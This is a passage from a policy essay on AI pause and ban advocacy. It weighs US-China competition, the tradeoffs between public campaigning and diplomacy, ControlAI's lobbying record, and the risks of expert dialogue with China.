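In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November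 2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

None of these sources is neutral. The American official's view supports tighter controls, and people close to Chinese companies have reason to stress their originality. Some public evidence supports the claim of originality, since DeepSeek has published training methods that developers elsewhere have adopted, which a company that only copied could not have done. Followers also learn from leaders without distillation, for example by seeing which products work. Chinese developers would lose that guidance too if the Americans stopped.

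Supporters of this reply tend to overlook that a pause in training would leave existing American models in use. Chinese developers could keep distilling those models until they caught up, and would slow down only then. The table assumes a seven-month lag and measures progress in months at the pace of recent years.

| Length of the American pause | China keeps its full pace after drawing level | China slows to half pace | China slows to a fifth |
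|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month behind | 1 month behind | 1 month behind |
| 1 year | 5 months ahead | 2.5 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| 2 years | 17 months ahead | 8.5 months ahead | 3.4 months ahead |

The dispute over distillation makes no difference for a six-month pause, but a two-year pause could leave China either slightly ahead or far ahead, depending on which side is right. The real lag may be longer than seven months because American companies have stronger models that they have not released. But China could catch up faster if its chip shortage eases or its developers use American models to speed up their research.

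### A temporary pause and a lasting one

Public pressure on the United States alone could achieve a pause of a few months. The pause would use up most of the American lead over China without putting China ahead, and the time could go to safety research or talks. Chip factories would probably keep running, so American companies would restart with more computing power than before and might quickly make up much of the lost ground. That would reassure hawks, but a short pause might therefore delay dangerous systems by less time than the pause lasted.

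One company's recent delay suggests how little a slowdown achieves when competitors continue. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, December 2026). Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and its competitors have not stopped. A law covering every American developer should postpone those capabilities by much more per week of delay, because no American rival could use the time to get ahead.

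A lasting halt is different because it would get harder to maintain over time. The longer American developers wait, the further ahead Chinese developers could get, and the more pressure a president would face to let the Americans resume. Chip controls could delay this for some years, but probably not for the 20 that *A Narrow Path* proposes. Eventually the United States would have to get China's agreement or end the halt.

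Campaigners who win a six-month pause need to know what should happen before it expires. Congress could offer to extend the pause in return for inspections if American and Chinese officials had already worked out how to check each other's computing centers. Six months would be very little time to start that work from scratch.

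## Dividing effort between public campaigns and diplomacy

Few people can both run a public campaign and work out the details of an inspection scheme, so a funder or organizer has to decide how to divide resources between the two. The right division depends on the agreement being sought, because an incident channel and a verified halt face different obstacles.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Name the agreement, including what each country would have to do and how the others would check.
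2. Find the decision that blocks it now. This might be a Senate vote, a ministry's draft or a general's refusal to admit inspectors.
3. Ask who can move the person who makes that decision. For a senator it may be voters, and for a Chinese official it may be a professor on an advisory committee.
4. Choose the route that reaches those people, such as a public campaign, lobbying or expert dialogue.
5. Before spending anything, write down a sign, with a date, that would show the route had failed.

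The second step is the easiest to get wrong, because people tend to identify the obstacle they already know how to remove. A protest group will probably conclude that more protest was needed, while a former diplomat will probably point to a lack of diplomacy. One way to check the choice is to imagine that the chosen route succeeds completely and see what obstacles remain. For example, even if every British MP supported a treaty, the American president would still have to agree to negotiate one.

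The last step needs a date because supporters of a failing campaign can always say it needs more time. The table applies the procedure to five agreements as things stood in early December 2026. The entries are judgments, and the dates are suggestions.

| Agreement | Decision that blocks it | Who could move it | Route | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working incident channel | Both governments must settle which incidents to report and who answers | Officials who run the AI dialogue, and technical experts they trust | Expert advice | No agreed criteria or joint test of the line by the end of 2027 |
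| Binding safety tests in the United States | A vote in Congress | Voters and donors in the states of undecided senators | Campaigning and lobbying | Fewer than ten Republican backers for the leading bill by the end of 2027 |
| Binding Chinese rule on loss of control | Ministries must turn guidance into law, with the leadership's approval | Chinese scientists with advisory posts | Expert dialogue | The 2027 safety framework is still voluntary and has led to no binding rule |
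| Ban among willing states | One government must invite others to sign | Its ministers, and lawmakers in their party | Lobbying, backed by campaigning | No invitation by the end of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Verified halt | The American president and China's top leaders must agree to negotiate | Voters and advisers in the United States, senior scientists and officials in China | Campaigning and expert dialogue | Neither leader has endorsed talks on training limits by the end of 2028 |

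### A model for two reluctant governments

A verified halt is the hardest case because either the United States or China can block it. Suppose a lasting agreement requires that the United States is willing to sign, that China is willing to sign, and that the agreement survives once both have signed. If these three conditions are independent, the chance of a lasting agreement is the product of their probabilities.

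| | China is the more willing | The United States is the more willing |
|---|---|---|
| US willingness, Chinese willingness, durability | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.4 |
| Chance of a lasting agreement | 4% | 3.2% |
| After adding 0.1 to US willingness | 6% | 3.6% |
| After adding 0.1 to Chinese willingness | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| After adding 0.1 to durability | 5% | 4% |

Adding 0.1 to one factor raises the result by 0.1 times the product of the other two, so if the costs are equal, the smallest factor is always the best one to raise. But the costs may differ. In the first case, an extra 0.1 adds 2 percentage points in the United States and 0.8 in China, so work on China would be the better choice only if it cost less than two-fifths as much.

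Both governments currently look unwilling to agree to a verified halt. If each country's willingness is 0.1 and the third factor is 0.4, the chance of a halt is only 0.4%. Adding 0.2 to one country's willingness would raise it to 1.2%, while adding 0.1 to each would raise it to 1.6%. This is a modest argument for doing both public campaigns and diplomacy, but it depends on the first 0.1 being as easy to gain in Beijing as in Washington, and nobody knows whether it is.

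### Why the factors are not independent

Work on one factor usually changes the others, sometimes enough to reverse the answer. In the first case, suppose a bipartisan American campaign raises US willingness from 0.2 to 0.3. Chinese leaders might then worry less that the Senate would reject the treaty, and later presidents might find it harder to leave. If Chinese willingness rose to 0.55 and durability to 0.45, the chance of a lasting agreement would be 7.4% instead of 6%.

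Suppose the campaign gains the same support by telling Americans that China cannot be trusted with AI. If Chinese willingness falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the chance is 3.6%, lower than before the campaign started. The campaign does net harm whenever it pushes Chinese willingness below one-third. Its organizers might not notice, because American polls and votes in Congress would be moving in the direction they wanted.

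A single event can also change both governments' minds. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of an AI accident that frightens both. American willingness would be 0.6 and Chinese willingness 0.9 after the accident, compared with 0.1 and 0.4 without it. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.5, but the chance of a lasting agreement rises to 5.6%, and more than three-quarters of that comes from the accident. Treaty drafts and working contacts that governments could use within weeks of an accident are therefore worth funding now, even if nobody uses them in a quiet year.

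The model leaves out the terms of the agreement. A looser treaty might make both countries more willing to sign while doing much less to prevent a catastrophe, so the plan most likely to produce an agreement is not always the best one.

### What campaigners and experts can give each other

Campaigners can give a sympathetic politician a reason to act. PauseAI says that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support. The group concludes that excellent briefings will achieve little until politicians hear about AI from their own voters, and it wants AI safety funders to spend more on organizing. By its own account, it had spent less than $600,000 since 2023.

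Experts can give campaigners a demand that would work if a government accepted it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances while people kept their access to current, safe AI applications. Keeping that access is politically important because few voters would want to give up the AI they already use.

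A bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September shows what can go wrong. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). In Reason, a libertarian magazine that dislikes most regulation, Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits the bill would ban. If Schlangen is right about the definition, the sponsors have given opponents an easy way to frighten voters who use chatbots every day.

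Experts can also spot attempts to weaken a demand. Some people who work on AI safety fear that companies will welcome a treaty and then win an exemption for "safety research" that lets them carry on much as before. A specialist could find that clause in a draft, and a movement could then make it embarrassing for a senator to accept.

### How they get in each other's way

Hostile slogans about China are the most obvious danger, but friendly contact can also cause trouble. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, two Chinese professors who advise their government on AI, appeared on a panel with Sanders five months before he introduced his bill. An American opponent could now say that Beijing wanted the bill, and officials in Beijing could ask why government advisers had helped an American politician's campaign. Nothing suggests that the panel harmed either professor, but a private meeting would have carried less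 risk.

Campaigners can also make demands that no negotiator could meet, such as a worldwide halt within a month or unlimited American access to Chinese military sites. A subtler problem is refusing partial agreements. ControlAI, the British group behind *A Narrow Path*, campaigns only on extinction and counts staff time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. Its leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that vague worry about AI leads to half-measures that would not prevent superintelligence.

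This discipline makes the demand harder to dilute, but negotiators often have to start with partial agreements, as they did with the 1963 test ban. If campaigners denounced an American-Chinese agreement on safety testing as a betrayal, senators who supported a full halt might be afraid to vote for it. Campaigners could avoid this by announcing in advance which partial agreements they would welcome.

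Advocates who work privately with officials can lose access if those officials associate them with protesters. A minister who expects campaigners to publicize private remarks will stop making them. One person can sometimes fill both roles, as Norman Cousins did when he helped lead a campaign while carrying messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. But both leaders trusted him, and he did not publish his full account of the talks until 1972. Most advocates would do better to keep campaigning and diplomacy in separate organizations, which can share treaty drafts without sharing staff.

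### ControlAI's record with lawmakers

ControlAI has published the most detailed case for one way of dividing effort. Miotti and colleagues think governments will pursue a ban only if pressure comes from many directions at once, so ControlAI briefs lawmakers, advertises to the public and helps supporters write to their representatives. In March ControlAI (2026) said it had briefed 279 lawmakers. By August the total was more than 400 in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*.

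ControlAI's best results are in Britain. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that about three staff began contacting politicians in December 2024 without any connections. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed a statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Of these, 93 sat in the British Parliament and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Among politicians who met with the staff and did not already support the campaign, nearly half signed.

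Supporters in Britain also sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. A meeting produced about half a signature on average, roughly as much as 500 to 1,000 emails. The real difference is probably smaller, because some of the emails may have persuaded politicians to accept a meeting.

lgonza and a co-author compared this record with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. They disclose that they belong to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff helped to found. The comparison is also less flattering if it counts only MPs, who made up about half of the 93:

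| Campaign | MPs recruited per year | What helped it |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 35 | Little, since most politicians had not heard of the issue |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | About 35 | Parliament had already declared a climate emergency |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | About 87 | 61% of the public already wanted a referendum |

For three people and an unfamiliar subject, this is still an impressive result. The campaign has since gained a prominent insider. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading it in London by July, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

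The effect of the signatures is less clear. In March a group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI also drew up the bill to ban superintelligence that Alex Sobel introduced in September, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that the bill would also have Britain pursue an international ban. But bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, and the government opposes this one.

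In Britain, then, ministers make the decision that blocks a ban, but ControlAI has spent most of its time with people who are not ministers. It did brief the prime minister's office, but lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI chose to concentrate on Parliament, betting that enough lawmakers will eventually move the government. The government still does not support the bill.

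In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 of the 535 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices by the spring, with about one member of staff. It also says that supporters have sent American officials and lawmakers over 195,000 messages. It has not reported American signatures that could be compared with those in Britain.

### What $50 million would buy

Miotti and colleagues estimate that a budget of $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of securing an international ban, and $500 million about 30%. With $50 million, they would:

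- hire about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to offer every member a meeting within three to six months
- match their British work in the other G7 countries and the institutions of the European Union
- spend $16 million on advertising
- expand their base of supporters from 180,000 to 2 million.

About 2% of subscribers act when ControlAI asks them to contact a lawmaker. If that rate held, 2 million subscribers would send 40,000 messages each time, or about 75 for every member of Congress. The rate will probably fall as the list grows to include less committed people. ControlAI could compensate by concentrating on a few states where the messages would matter most.

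The 10% estimate deserves little weight. Miotti and colleagues say that it comes mostly from gut feeling, and a reader quoted in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected that they had given no reason to prefer 30% to 3% or 0.3% for the larger budget. Still, the figures imply diminishing returns. Each percentage point would cost $5 million a year up to $50 million, and each of the next 20 points would cost $22.5 million a year. Even a donor who fully trusted ControlAI should therefore consider other work once the group had its first $50 million.

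China is the plan's largest gap. ControlAI puts the G7 first because it is confident that democratic pressure can influence those countries. For its estimate, it then assumes that either China will decide a ban serves its interests or the coalition will be strong enough to deter China from building superintelligence. Deterrence would mean threatening a nuclear-armed country over a technology its leaders consider vital, and the coalition could hardly do that without the United States. The other possibility depends on persuading Beijing, and the plan has no separate budget for that.

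### Who can do the work in China

ControlAI could not repeat its London work from an office in Beijing. Under a Chinese law in force since 2017, a foreign nonprofit must register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, or report each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. It may not raise money in China or fund political activity, and Chinese organizations may not accept money from one that has not followed these rules. A foreign grant for a Chinese protest movement would almost certainly be illegal, and the Chinese recipients would face most of the punishment.

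The law treats exchanges between universities and scientific institutes separately, so Berkeley can hold a workshop with Tsinghua much more easily than PauseAI can. PauseAI hopes to expand in Asia, where it has no organized presence yet. Expansion may be realistic in Japan or South Korea. In mainland China, a chapter would combine independent organizing with foreign ties, and its members would take a serious personal risk for very little influence.

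Even approved exchanges are risky for Chinese scientists. China's counterespionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security without clearly defining them. A scientist who wants to describe how a Chinese model failed a safety test may not know whether that is allowed. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travel to the United States.

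Chinese students who protest abroad also face some risk. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that police in China had pressured the families of some students who joined political protests overseas. A march about AI is much less sensitive than one about Tiananmen Square, but organizers should still ask Chinese participants before photographing them or publishing their names.

Organizers of expert dialogues can reduce these risks by letting a Chinese institution host, agreeing on the topics beforehand and allowing people to attend without signing anything. They should also not claim credit when a Chinese ministry adopts one of their ideas, since an official may not want colleagues to know that it came from foreigners. This makes dialogues hard to evaluate, because the organizers of a successful one may have nothing they can safely publish, whereas ControlAI can show a donor a rising count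 of signatures. A funder who ranks projects by countable results will tend to underfund dialogues.

ControlAI's proposed advertising budget is more than 100 times the $150,000 that the Packard Foundation gave the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2026, but money is not the main limit on dialogues. They most need people whom both sides trust, and the same few names keep appearing. Yoshua Bengio, for example, helped start those dialogues and also leads the international scientific report on AI. A larger grant would not give him more time, but it could pay for younger researchers to spend several years working with colleagues in the other country. Most of them would not have much influence until the 2030s.

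American tax law also affects the division of effort. Private foundations face penalties if they earmark grants for lobbying, and donors to ControlAI's American branch cannot deduct their gifts. Foundation money therefore suits dialogue and treaty research, and lobbying depends more on individuals willing to give up the deduction.

A large funder who wants a verified halt could reasonably start by funding as much expert dialogue as trusted people have time to run. That would probably take a small part of the budget, and most of the rest could go to campaigning and lobbying in the United States. Individuals should base their choice more on their own position than on this ratio. A safety researcher who speaks Mandarin and has friends at Tsinghua is probably too useful to that dialogue to risk being photographed at a protest. Most volunteers will never meet a Chinese official, but they could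 visit their representative next month.
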